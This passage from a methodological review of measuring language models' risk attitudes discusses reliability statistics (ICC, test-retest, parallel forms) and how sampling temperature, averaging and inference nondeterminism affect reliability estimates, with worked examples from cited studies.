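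A trait claim about a group of models requires mainly that their rank order stay stable. A claim about one model is harder to support with rank order, because the model's rank depends on which other models are in the group. If a developer releases five even more cautious models, the model that used to be the most cautious moves to the middle of the ranking without having changed. A large change in one model can also occur despite a high correlation for the group.

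Risk attitude has an advantage over extraversion here because risk neutrality provides a fixed reference point. "This model is risk-averse" means that its certainty equivalent is below expected value. That claim requires absolute stability, at least in the sense that the model stays on the same side of neutrality by a similar margin. "This model is cautious for a language model" compares it with other models, so it requires rank-order stability. Absolute stability seems more important for claiming that a single model has a trait, but it is not sufficient, since a trait must also distinguish the model from others.

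Questionnaires with several scales allow another test, which doesn't require comparing the model with other models. This test measures ipsative stability, the extent to which one subject's scores on the different scales stay in the same order. On the DOSPERT, for instance, a researcher could check whether a model always rates itself as more likely to take recreational risks than ethical ones.

### The persona or the default model

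Some researchers would look for traits in the character that a model plays, not in the model. According to the Persona Selection Model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah proposed in 2026, a language model learns from its training text to produce many characters, and later training narrows them to versions of a helpful assistant. On this view, the assistant could be risk-averse even though the network that produces it has no risk attitude.

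Evidence that traits change together fits the theory that training selects a character. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three models to show particular traits and measured what else changed. Fine-tuning the models to like risk also made all three more willing to comply with harmful requests, as if it had brought out a more reckless character. But if training only selected a character, different ways of training the same trait should have similar side effects. The side effects of fine-tuning on examples correlated at only 0.42 with those of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for showing the trait, compared with 0.71 for the same fine-tuning on other models. Hunter and colleagues regard this as a challenge to the strong form of the theory.

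Personas are also weak candidates for a subject. Kocielnik and colleagues found that personas made models' self-descriptions more consistent between sessions but did not make their behaviour match those descriptions. In *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026), simulated people usually reacted to events in the right direction, but the correlations within each person were around 0.05, compared with 0.20 to 0.70 in real people. If a prompt describes a nervous pensioner, a low certainty equivalent mostly shows that the model followed the prompt.

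One argument for treating the default model (the model without an assigned character) as the subject is that many users get this version. There is also some evidence that models behave in characteristic ways whatever the task. After removing task and harness effects, Zhao and colleagues kept the 79 of 318 behavioural features that were stable within tasks, consistent across tasks and different between models. Their thresholds were lenient, since a feature could pass even if models accounted for only 10% of its remaining variance. None of the six factors they derived is a risk attitude, though the one they call "deliberate" may be related.

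The default model is probably the better subject for a claim about a model's own risk attitude, but a researcher can test this by giving several models the same personas. Suppose model A values the gamble at 4 tokens as a retired clerk and 8 as a racing driver, while model B values it at 6 and 10. The persona has the larger effect, but A values the gamble 2 tokens lower than B in both roles, and that difference could reflect a trait of the models. If A were more cautious than B as the clerk but bolder as the driver, there would be little reason to call either model more cautious overall.

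## Test–retest and parallel-forms reliability

If a test of risk attitude works for a group of models, the models that look cautious today should look cautious again tomorrow, and they should still look cautious after the researcher rewords the questions. The usual measure of this agreement is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that lies between subjects:

ICC = between-subject variance / total variance

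A researcher can calculate the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) from repeated runs. Suppose each model takes the test k times. W is the variance of a model's scores around its own average, averaged over the models, and M is the variance of the models' averages. Noise remaining in those averages adds about W/k to M. The between-model variance B is therefore about M − W/k, and the ICC of a single run is B / (B + W).

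A small W gives a high ICC only if the models differ from one another, as the earlier comparison of two groups with the same error showed. If all the models give one identical answer on every run, both variances are zero and the ICC is undefined, even though the models are perfectly stable.

Some versions of the ICC also fall when all subjects shift together. Suppose the variance between models is B = 1, the variance within models is W = 0.25, and every model's certainty equivalent rises by one token between two sessions. The ordinary correlation between the sessions stays at 0.80, because every model shifts by the same amount. The ICC for absolute agreement falls to 1 / 1.75, or 0.57, because its denominator also includes the variance between sessions, which is 0.5 here. It is therefore the better measure for claims about absolute stability, while the correlation suits claims about rank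 order.

### The reliability paradox

In human subjects, a task can produce a consistent average effect without consistently ranking individuals. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) tested 154 students on seven well-known laboratory tasks, with each student doing three or four, and retested them three weeks later. In one task, students saw a large letter made up of many copies of a small letter and had to respond to either the large letter or the small ones. People usually respond faster to the large letter. This effect was robust and about the same size in both sessions, yet its intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0. Students who showed a stronger effect in the first session did not tend to show a stronger one in the second.

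An effect that nearly everyone shows to the same degree is easy to detect and replicate in experiments, but it is bad for ranking people because they differ very little on it.

Another of the tasks shows that reliability depends on how much people differ, not just on the size of the error. Students indicated which way an arrow pointed while the symbols next to it pointed the same way or the opposite way. The score was the extra time they needed when the directions conflicted. Its standard error of measurement was 15 milliseconds in two separate groups, but its ICC was 0.40 in the first and 0.57 in the second. The first group's reaction times without a conflict had a larger error, 24 milliseconds, but a higher ICC, 0.74, because students differ more in general speed than in how much a conflict slows them down. A questionnaire on impulsive behaviour, designed to distinguish between people,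 had ICCs of 0.70 to 0.91.

Experimenters and trait researchers mean different things by "reliable". Luck Lab's *Why experimentalists should ignore reliability and focus on precision* argues that reliability is the wrong way to judge data when the aim is to compare groups or conditions. Precision, as the paper uses the term, is close to what stability means for a language model.

The extra time in the arrow task is a difference score, meaning one measurement subtracted from another. Such scores tend to be unreliable because the subtraction removes much of the differences between subjects but keeps the errors of both measurements. Rankings of models by how much more cautious they become when the stakes rise will probably have the same problem, even if each model's caution at any one level of stakes is easy to measure.

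### Five runs of a questionnaire

In an early study of language models, *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models*, Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2024) gave six models a 50-item version of the DOSPERT questionnaire five times each and expressed the scores as percentages of the maximum. The standard deviation over the five runs was between 0.36 and 2.23 points. Zeng and colleagues inferred largely from this small variation that the models have a fairly stable risk trait. They also took the differences between the models' scores as evidence of distinct "risk personalities".

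The paper does not report a reliability coefficient, but a rough one can be calculated from its figures. The models' median scores ranged from 38.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61.2 for LLaMA 3.2-3b. The medians are safer to use than the means, because the mean printed for Claude is 70.19, which is impossible when its highest score was 40. The variance of the medians is about 60 and the average variance within a model is about 1.8, so the ICC is about 0.97. These six models therefore did differ reliably on this questionnaire. The small standard deviations alone do not show this, because they could have been just as small if all six models had scored 50.

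The separate domains of the questionnaire come closer to that situation. Zeng and colleagues gave domain scores for twelve models from a single run. Financial scores ranged from 36 to 80, while ethical scores ranged from 20 to 28. Five models had the minimum ethical score of 20 because they rated every unethical act as extremely unlikely. If a repeat run typically moved a domain score by 2 points, equivalent to a one-point change on one item, reliability would be about 0.98 for financial risks and 0.49 for ethical risks. The real error is probably smaller for models at the minimum, whose scores can only move up. The ethical score can't rank models that all reject unethical acts, even though their answers are very stable.

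Zeng and colleagues also used the same prompt in all five runs to eliminate its influence on the results. But if the wording made some models more cautious than others, it did so in every run and became part of their true scores, so detecting the effect requires parallel forms.

### The same questions in other words

Early language models often failed this kind of test. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, asked 17 models 693 questions from 39 psychological questionnaires at temperature 0. They then made changes that should not affect the answers, such as ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon. GPT-4 gave the same answer to 88% of the questions, and Meta's Llama 2 7B-Chat to 33%. Repeating the original prompt at temperature 0 would not have revealed this inconsistency, because the answers would have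 been nearly identical.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* that models' personality scores varied more than people's when the test was repeated, and were less consistent when the items were reworded. They conclude that a model's personality depends on its input and lacks the long-term stability of a human one. This is good evidence that those models were unstable, but greater variability doesn't by itself mean lower reliability, since models could vary more than people from one test to the next and also differ more from each other.

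More recent models do better with a questionnaire written for them. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) used two scales to measure how models describe their inner lives. One covers things that developers tend to train models to deny, such as distress, loss of control and a wish for power. The other covers things that models may claim freely, such as warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning. Each scale has 24 items in three forms. The first form uses the original items from human questionnaires, the second paraphrases them, and the third expresses the same idea through different examples. "Unable to relax" becomes "I find it hard to relax" in the second form and a statement about a body that stays wound up for no reason in the third.

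Across 41 models, scores on different forms of the same scale correlated at 0.84 on average. Scores on different scales correlated at only 0.27, so a general tendency of some models to give high ratings does not fully explain the agreement between forms. Neither scale measures risk attitude, but the same design would work well for the DOSPERT. For example, a third form could replace its sky-diving item with one about climbing without a rope.

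### One gamble in many versions

The closest equivalent for gambles is the stability experiment of Mikaelson and colleagues, which used their gamble for 20 tokens or nothing, the eleven sure amounts and 50 repetitions of each choice. They varied the test in six ways:

- the answer format (multiple choice, free text or the structured data format JSON)
- the order of the two options
- whether the model saw all eleven sure amounts together or each in a separate conversation
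- whether the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer
- the wording, in 37 versions with the same information (such as "5 in 10 times" for "50% chance")
- an added sentence, in 31 versions (for example, that a financial adviser would review the answer)

They tested fifteen OpenAI models, from the GPT-4 to the GPT-5.6 generation, on the first four variations. They also tested four frontier models on all of them except the one on reasoning, because some of these models always reason. The temperature was 1 throughout.

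The results for the frontier models are in tokens, and a higher number means a less stable model. The first row gives the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent over repetitions of one prompt. The other rows give the largest difference in certainty equivalents that a variation produced. For the rewordings and the added sentences, Mikaelson and colleagues calculated this difference using only the 80% of results that varied least.

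| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repetition) | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |
| Rewording | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Added sentence | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5 is clearly the least stable of the four. The paper's text describes it as substantially more stable than the others, but this is inconsistent with the numbers. The mistake probably comes from using "stability" for a measure of instability.

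Chance can't explain how much Opus 5's certainty equivalent varies with wording. With a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens, a certainty equivalent based on 50 repetitions has a standard error of about 0.312 / √50, or 0.044 tokens. If wording had no real effect, that much noise would typically produce a largest difference among 37 versions of a little under 0.2 tokens. The observed difference was 0.86 tokens, even with the most extreme fifth of the results removed.

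The rows are harder to compare with each other, because the largest difference between versions tends to grow with the number of versions. The 0.950 for two option orders therefore probably indicates a stronger effect than the 0.907 for 31 added sentences. Some of the variations are also questionable as parallel forms. A person who learns that a financial adviser will check the answer has a reason to be more careful, and seeing all the amounts together could make it easier to compare them with the gamble's expected value. A model that reacts to such changes might have a coherent risk attitude that takes them into account. The order of the options is a fairer test, because no sensible attitude to risk depends on it.

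Mikaelson and colleagues link their two kinds of measure to test–retest and parallel-forms reliability. Neither is a reliability coefficient, because both describe one model at a time and don't use the differences between models. They are the right measures for a developer who wants to know how Opus 5 will behave tomorrow, but they don't establish whether the test could rank the four models the same way twice.

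Among the fifteen OpenAI models, newer models were mostly more stable than older ones, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones of the same generation. The newer models were also more alike. Average certainty equivalents varied among the older models, with 7.23 tokens for GPT-4 mini and 10.02 for GPT-4.1 mini, but were close to risk neutral for all sizes of GPT-5.6. Variance therefore shrank both within and between models, so reliability improved only if the variance within models shrank faster.

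### Nine models that mostly agree

Another of Mikaelson and colleagues' experiments includes more models, which makes it possible to see how much the differences between them matter. Nine models chose between the same gamble and sure amounts while playing for their own tokens. Their certainty equivalents were:

| Model | Certainty equivalent (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 |
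| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 |

The variance between these scores is about 0.126. Without Llama 4 Maverick it is about 0.027, so that model accounts for most of the variance.

If the error in each score has a standard deviation of 0.1 tokens, about what the confidence interval for Kimi K3 implies, the error variance is 0.01. The variance between observed scores, which already includes error, is 0.126 with all nine models, so reliability is 1 − 0.01/0.126, or 0.92. Without Llama, that variance is 0.027 and reliability is 1 − 0.01/0.027, or about 0.62, so the test looks mediocre even though the other eight models behave exactly as before.

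Reliability can fall even when every remaining model becomes more stable. Suppose that Llama leaves the group and the error of each remaining model also shrinks by a fifth, to 0.08 tokens. The true variance among the eight models is then about 0.017 and the error variance is 0.0064, so reliability drops from 0.92 to about 0.72.

Parallel-forms correlations are just as fragile in such a group. If a second version of the test gave eight of the nine models exactly the same scores and moved only Opus 5, from 9.10 to 10.05, the correlation between the two versions would be 0.58. Without Llama it would be −0.80, even though seven of the eight remaining models had not changed. It would be negative because Opus 5 would have the lowest score on one version and the highest on the other, while the other scores are too close together to offset this. The shift of 0.95 tokens is as large as the one Mikaelson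 and colleagues found when they changed the order of the options.

A finer set of sure amounts might help a little. Four of the five models at 9.50 took the gamble when the alternative was 9 tokens and the sure amount when it was 10, so their switching points could be anywhere in between. Steps of a tenth of a token would reveal any differences. But if these models all choose the option with the higher expected value, they would all switch just below 10 tokens and remain tied however fine the steps were. Including gambles on which the models disagree, such as those with much larger stakes, would work better, just as designers of intelligence tests leave out questions that everybody gets right.

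A low reliability coefficient can therefore have two causes. The models may be erratic, which counts against their having any risk attitude, or they may be steady but nearly identical. In the second case, they could all be risk-neutral, for example, but risk attitude would not be a trait on which they differ. To distinguish the two cases, researchers need to report the variance within models and the variance between them, not just the ratio.

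### Eight months between tests

Most of the repetitions described so far took place within a single study, but Plisiecki and colleagues repeated a test after about eight months. Of the 50 models in their original study, 41 were still available, and these answered the same items again, also at temperature 1. Each model answered each item once per session, in a new conversation.

Answers to single items correlated at 0.56 on average between the two sessions. People are about as consistent when they answer a single question about risk. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.47 over two years for a question about willingness to take financial risks in a large American survey, and 0.54 for a similar question in the Berlin retest of the study by Frey and colleagues. In the American survey, which offered four possible answers, 41% of people chose a different one the second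 time.

Scores on Plisiecki and colleagues' two 24-item scales were much more consistent, with a correlation of 0.93 over eight months for both scales. Lin gives 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks for a well-established human personality questionnaire.

The retest correlation is 0.56 for single answers but 0.93 for scale scores because averaging reduces noise, as the Spearman–Brown formula describes. A correlation of 0.56 means that about 44% of the variance in a single answer is noise. If the noise in the 24 answers is independent, averaging them divides its variance by 24, which leaves less than 2% of a single answer's variance. The variance that the items share doesn't average out, so the variance of the average score is still about 25% to 42% of a single answer's, judging from the scales' internal consistency. Noise then makes up roughly 4% to 7% of the variance in scale scores, so the scales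 should have retest correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 even if the models didn't change. Since the observed correlation is 0.93, change over the eight months can account for very little of the difference between the two sets of scores.

Plisiecki and colleagues could also make a more direct comparison, because their original study happened to include some items twice. The two answers to the same item correlated at 0.53, and answers given eight months apart correlated about as strongly.

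A study of risk attitudes that gives each model a single gamble once will probably underestimate how consistently the models differ. Averaging over many gambles would help, as averaging over items does, but only if the gambles measure something in common on which the models differ.

The high correlations also depend on which models are tested. When Plisiecki and colleagues gave the final questionnaire to 206 models with public weights, many of them small, two items that appeared twice correlated at only 0.25 and 0.49 with their repeats. The retest also covered only 41 of the original 50 models, because providers had withdrawn the other nine. If models that providers keep available also change less, the retest slightly overstates stability.

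### Repetition from a fresh start

We learn less from retesting a model than from retesting a person, even after eight months. Between sessions a person sleeps, works, perhaps loses money, and forgets the first set of answers, so if the score stays the same, the attitude behind it has survived those changes. A model with fixed weights starts each new conversation from the same state, so the retest differs from the first test only in the random draws and in the software and hardware that run the model.

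Lin likewise argues that repeating a test on a model that keeps no memory between sessions measures the randomness in its responses, not the stability of a trait over time. This also explains why Plisiecki and colleagues found the same agreement within one study as over eight months. For a commercial model, retesting after a longer interval mainly checks whether the provider has changed something. This check is useful because a silent update could invalidate a risk profile, but passing it does not show that the model's risk attitude would stay the same if circumstances changed.

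The same caution applies to very high correlations between runs. Across 25 models, Contreras found correlations of at least 0.965 for every factor of a self-report questionnaire. Contreras describes this as fundamentally different from human retest reliability, in which memory, mood and context introduce noise. The correlations mean that the models differ consistently from one another in how they answer from a fresh start.

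Repeating a question in the same conversation can overstate reliability, because the model has access to its earlier answer and may repeat it to stay consistent, much as a person might if retested after five minutes. Caching software, which returns a stored reply when the same prompt arrives again, can produce false agreement even across separate conversations. Lin recommends turning caching off or adding a unique identifier to each prompt.

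A more demanding retest would put something between the two measurements. A researcher could measure each model's certainty equivalents over a range of gambles, then measure them again in new conversations after the model has worked on an unrelated task for an hour, lost several bets in a row, or read about a bankruptcy. All the models might become more cautious after losing, which would lower the absolute agreement between the sessions but not the correlation. If the models that were most cautious at first were still the most cautious afterwards, the retest would be evidence of a lasting difference between them. Fifty more runs from a blank conversation would only measure the starting point more precisely.

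## What sampling temperature does to reliability estimates

The reliability of a single run depends on how random each model's answers are, which the experimenter partly controls by choosing the sampling temperature. The same models can therefore get a poor or a perfect reliability coefficient on the same question.

### One choice at several temperatures

Before a token is drawn, the model gives every possible token a raw score called a logit. Suppose a prompt asks for a one-token answer, either the gamble or the sure amount, and let z be the gamble's logit minus the sure amount's. If no other token has a real chance, the model picks the gamble at temperature T with probability

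p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A model with a positive z leans towards the gamble, and a model with z = 0 is indifferent. If a run scores 1 for the gamble and 0 for the sure amount, the variance of a model's scores is p(1 − p). The intraclass correlation for a single run is then

reliability = Var(p) / [Var(p) + mean of p(1 − p)]

where Var(p) is the variance of the probabilities across models.

Suppose four hypothetical models have log-odds of gambling of z = −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2 at a temperature of 1, which give probabilities of 0.12, 0.38, 0.62 and 0.88. The variance between models is 0.08 and the average variance within them is 0.17, so reliability is 0.08 / 0.25 = 0.32. At a temperature of 0.25, the probabilities are nearly 0, 0.12, 0.88 and nearly 1, and reliability is 0.79. As the temperature approaches 0, two models always gamble, two never do, and reliability approaches 1. Reliability rises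 even though the models have not changed, and the models with z = 0.5 and z = 2 become indistinguishable in their behavior.

Lowering the temperature doesn't always increase reliability. Suppose the experimenter improves the gamble so much that every z rises by 2.5 and all four models prefer it.

| Temperature | Reliability, original gamble | Reliability, better gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
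| 1 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.005 |

As the temperature falls, reliability with the better gamble peaks at around 0.5 and then collapses, because the differences between the models shrink faster than the remaining noise. At exactly 0, every model gambles every time, so the reliability coefficient is undefined. A low temperature therefore produces high reliability only on questions where the models choose differently.

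### The number of runs

Averaging over runs also raises reliability. If a single run has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k independent runs:

reliability of k runs = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For the original gamble at a temperature of 1, 30 runs raise reliability from 0.32 to about 0.93. To reach 0.90, an experimenter would need 3 runs at a temperature of 0.25, but 20 at 1 and 70 at 2.

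A reliability coefficient therefore means little unless the study also reports the temperature and the number of runs averaged. Two studies using the same models, prompt and temperature could correctly report 0.32 and 0.93 if they averaged different numbers of runs. The formula also covers only the noise that differs from run to run, so extra runs don't remove the effects of wording.

### What temperature leaves in place

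In a one-token choice, temperature doesn't move the point of indifference. When the logit difference z is 0, the probability of the gamble is 50% at any temperature above 0. On the token ladder, suppose the logit difference in favour of a sure amount x is a + bx. Temperature divides both a and b by T, so the curve still crosses 50% at the same certainty equivalent, x = −a/b, and only its steepness changes.

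Changing the temperature shifts some risk scores. On the Holt and Laury price list, a risk-neutral subject makes four safe choices, while a subject that answers at random makes five on average. Raising the temperature therefore moves a risk-neutral model's score towards five, which looks slightly risk-averse. It also moves average questionnaire ratings towards the middle of the scale. For example, if a model at a temperature of 1 rates an unethical act on the DOSPERT as 1 with a probability of 60%, 2 with 30% and 3 with 10%, its average rating is 1.5. The average rises to about 1.7 at a temperature of 2 and falls to exactly 1 at 0.

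Even the certainty equivalent can move if the model reasons before it answers, because temperature then also affects which reasoning it writes. Suppose a model's first words commit it to one of three lines of reasoning. At a temperature of 1, it has a 40% chance of calculating expected values, which leads it to gamble. It has a 35% chance of writing that a guaranteed amount is safer and a 25% chance of writing about the risk of getting nothing, and both lead it to take the sure amount. Lower temperatures make the most likely opening, the calculation, even more likely, so the model gambles 46% of the time at 0.5, 58% at 0.25 and always at 0. At a temperature of 1, its certainty equivalent is therefore below the sure amount on offer, while at 0.25 it is above that amount.

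Reasoning can also make the final answer less random without any change in temperature. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told models to choose one of two letters with a stated probability, for example 25%. When the two probabilities were unequal, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, at a temperature of 1, picked the less likely letter in 1,450 of 3,840 immediate answers but only 46 of 3,840 after reasoning. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 never picked the less likely letter after reasoning. A test of models that reason could therefore look very reliable at a temperature of 1, much as a test of one-token answers does at a low temperature.

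### Choice noise and risk aversion

Economists used a parameter like temperature long before language models existed. In a random-utility model, each option has a utility plus a random shock, and the subject picks the option with the highest total. The noise parameter sets the size of the shocks. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that a language model's choice of token exactly matches this model when the logits are the utilities, the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve), and temperature sets their size.

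Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios with a single token. They modelled the logit difference as

z = κ(Δμ − βΔR)

Here Δμ is the difference in expected return, and ΔR is the difference in average squared return, the measure of risk. The parameter β is the model's risk aversion, and κ is how strongly a difference in value affects its logits. Since choices depend on z/T, they reveal only the ratio κ/T. A model with κ = 1 at a temperature of 1 has the same choice probabilities as a model with κ = 2 at a temperature of 2, so no number of choices can distinguish them. Researchers can work out κ if they set the temperature themselves, but not if they are testing a finished product with unknown settings.

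Risk aversion is easier to recover, because the sampling temperature T cancels out of the risk-aversion coefficient β. Recovering it requires choices that vary both return and risk, since a single pair of portfolios isn't enough to distinguish strong risk aversion with a lot of noise from slight risk aversion with little noise.

The models differed far more in κ than in risk aversion. Estimates of risk aversion, β, varied by a factor of nearly four, while those of κ ranged from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B, a factor of almost 40. One example choice is between a portfolio with a 5% expected return and a 10% standard deviation and one with a 12% expected return and a 20% standard deviation. From the fitted values, Llama should take the riskier portfolio about 53% of the time and Gemma more than 99.9% of the time. Llama's β is about twice as high as Gemma's, but with Gemma's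 κ it would still take the riskier portfolio 99% of the time, so nearly all of the difference in this choice comes from the noise in Llama's choices. A study that scores models by their share of risky choices could therefore produce a reliable ranking that mostly reflects κ.

### Zero temperature

Many researchers set the temperature to 0 to remove noise, but this does not make a model perfectly repeatable. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In msuiche's example from *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. Providers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is often why answers vary at temperature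 0. msuiche reports that in the company's own test, 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model produced 80 different outputs.

For one-token answers the effect is small. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model through 32,640 next-token decisions, first one text at a time and then in batches of 32. The likeliest token changed in 62 of them, or 0.19%, and in all 62 the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. At a temperature of 1, such a gap corresponds to a choice of about 51% to 49% at most. On a price list, rounding errors of this size could flip an answer only where the model is almost indifferent. (The errors are eight times as large in bfloat16, a less precise number format that is common in practice.)

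Longer answers are much less repeatable, because one changed token changes the context for every later token. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a model write out solutions to school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the solutions differed in at least one place between the two batch sizes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, tiny early differences can grow into different chains of thought and affect accuracy. A reasoning model at temperature 0 might therefore give a different certainty equivalent when the server is busy. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) points out that rounding errors, unlike temperature, can change which of two tokens is more likely.

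Even if an experimenter removes these errors too and gets a thousand identical answers, this is no evidence of a trait, because any program without random draws repeats itself, including a language model with random, untrained weights.

Sampling at temperature 0 also hides how strong a preference is. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, imagine a model that chooses between Pampers and Huggies diapers before and after a price cut for Pampers. If the cut raises the probability of choosing Pampers from 0.49 to 0.51, the choice at temperature 0 flips. If it raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.49, the choice stays the same, even though the probability has changed far more. A risk test at temperature 0 can likewise exaggerate a trivial difference between two models and miss a large one.

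A model may give the same answer every time without that answer depending on the options. Foster also had models play a game in which one player tries to match the other's choice. In one version, the payoffs gave the first player no reason to prefer either action, and Gemma 4 chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each action first equally often, so the overall split was exactly 50–50 even though Gemma never varied its answer to any single prompt. On a price list presented in both option orders, such a model would appear indifferent unless the experimenter looked at each order separately.

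### Studies that vary the temperature

Researchers who compare temperatures mostly find that rankings hardly change. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated how much GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini valued various outcomes, and the estimates correlated at more than 0.99 across temperatures. The number of answers per question made more difference than temperature did. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B compared 15 countries at temperatures from 0 to 1. Its rankings at lower temperatures correlated at 0.976 or more with its ranking at 1, and countries moved an average of at most about half a place. But the number of significant differences between contexts rose from 22 of 60 at a temperature of 1 to between 25 and 31 at lower temperatures, as one would expect with less noise.

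When a model chooses between two options with a single token, temperature changes the probability of each choice, but it can't change which option the model prefers or which of two models prefers it more strongly. Temperature can therefore change a reliability coefficient a lot while barely changing how models rank.

The effect of temperature on questionnaire scores is less settled. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes one study in which temperature significantly affected GPT-3's scores on five of the six dimensions of the HEXACO personality test, and another in which its effect on Big Five scores varied between models. *Beyond BFI* (2025) concludes that its questionnaire is robust to temperature. Over temperatures from 0 to 0.99, the highest of Qwen2-72B's three scores stayed between 0.57 and 0.60, while GPT-4o's ranged from 0.48 to 0.57. GPT-4o's variation seems too large to ignore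 when comparing the two models.

*RealBehavior* (2023) found that temperature had very little effect on the Big Five scores of three GPT-3 models. However, at temperatures above 0 it used the most common of four sampled answers to each question. The most likely answer is the same at every temperature, so using the most common answer removes most of the effect that the comparison was meant to detect.

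Foster varied the temperature for three models that answered with a single token. Higher temperatures generally pushed choices in the game towards 50%. In the task with stated probabilities, though, Gemma 4 chose the more likely of two unequal options in all 23,040 of its answers at temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. Its logit differences must have been so large that temperature had no practical effect.

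High temperatures also produce invalid replies. Foster required at least 95% of replies to be valid, and in the game Nemotron fell below that threshold at a temperature of 1.25, Qwen3.8 at 1.5 and Gemma 4 at 2. If a researcher discards the invalid replies, each model's score rests on a different share of its runs.

These studies measured personality, preferences among outcomes, and play in games, so they are not direct evidence about certainty equivalents. A good test would give the same models the token ladder at several temperatures, with and without reasoning.

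### Token probabilities or repeated runs

A researcher who can see the logits does not need to sample one-token answers. Buchanan and Foster read the logits of their seven open-weight models directly, so temperature did not affect their estimates. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song et al., 2026) similarly used the probabilities of answer tokens to score the DOSPERT, the card task and the balloon game. Sun and Zhang prove that such probabilities equal the long-run average of repeated choices if the temperature is 1 and the software excludes no tokens. In their study of simulated shoppers, using the probabilities took about a twentieth of the computation that repeated sampling needed. Contreras found a correlation of 0.999 between scores from token probabilities and scores from repeated sampling in the seven models for which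 token probabilities were available.

Logits also allow a better correction for option order. Suppose a model's logit for the gamble is 0.5 higher than its logit for the other option, but the model adds 4 to the logit of whichever option comes first. The difference is then 4.5 when the gamble comes first and −3.5 when it comes second. Averaging these differences gives the correct 0.5, which corresponds to gambling 62% of the time at a temperature of 1. Averaging the two choice probabilities gives 51%, which looks like indifference.

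Reading a model's choice probabilities directly, instead of sampling its answers, removes sampling noise but makes retest reliability almost meaningless. The same prompt gives practically the same score every time, apart from rounding, so nearly any difference between models counts as reliable. Testing whether those differences hold up requires new wordings or new gambles.

The method is also less useful when the model reasons first. The probability of the final answer then depends on the reasoning the model happened to write, so the researcher still has to generate many chains of reasoning and average over them. If each chain makes the answer nearly certain, as in Foster's experiments, the probability is close to 0 or 1 and adds no information beyond the choice itself.

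For reasoning models, and for commercial models that hide their probabilities, the best remedy is usually to run the model many times at the temperature that users will get. Near the point of indifference, estimating a 50% share to within five percentage points takes nearly 400 runs, and a price list has many rows. Lin suggests continuing until the confidence interval is narrow enough instead of fixing the number of runs in advance.

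Lin also recommends checking that results hold at different temperatures and other sampling settings, and treats this as a separate kind of reliability with no counterpart in human testing. For a risk attitude, the researcher would report the certainty equivalents and the variance between and within models at each temperature. The variance within models may well rise with temperature. If the order of the models changed, the ranking would depend on a software setting and would be hard to call a ranking of the models' own attitudes.

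### Is a temperature of 1 the natural choice?

A good argument for a temperature of 1 is that it leaves the model's learned next-token probabilities unchanged. Any other temperature alters them, so the results partly reflect the experimenter's choice of setting. *Utility Engineering* uses 1 as the default for language modelling, and Buchanan and Foster fixed the temperature at 1 to preserve each model's own logit scale.

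However, that scale has no obvious psychological meaning. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further, which can make its probabilities more extreme without changing which answer is most likely. The estimates of κ suggest that running every model at a temperature of 1 does little to standardise them. If Gemma 4 31B could choose only between the two portfolios, its temperature would have to be about 38 for it to respond to differences in value as weakly as Llama 3.1 8B does at 1. The setting may also work differently across providers. In pretests for *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's models were almost completely deterministic at temperatures below 1. Some providers don't let users set the temperature, and Foster had to run Claude Haiku 5.5 at its default.

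Sampling at a temperature of 1 is a sensible convention for comparing studies, but it doesn't measure a model's true amount of noise. A developer who plans to run an investment assistant at 0.3 should test it at 0.3, especially if it reasons before it answers. A researcher who claims that one model is more risk-averse than another should rely on certainty equivalents or logits and show that the difference persists across temperatures.

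## Convergent and discriminant validity across traits and methods

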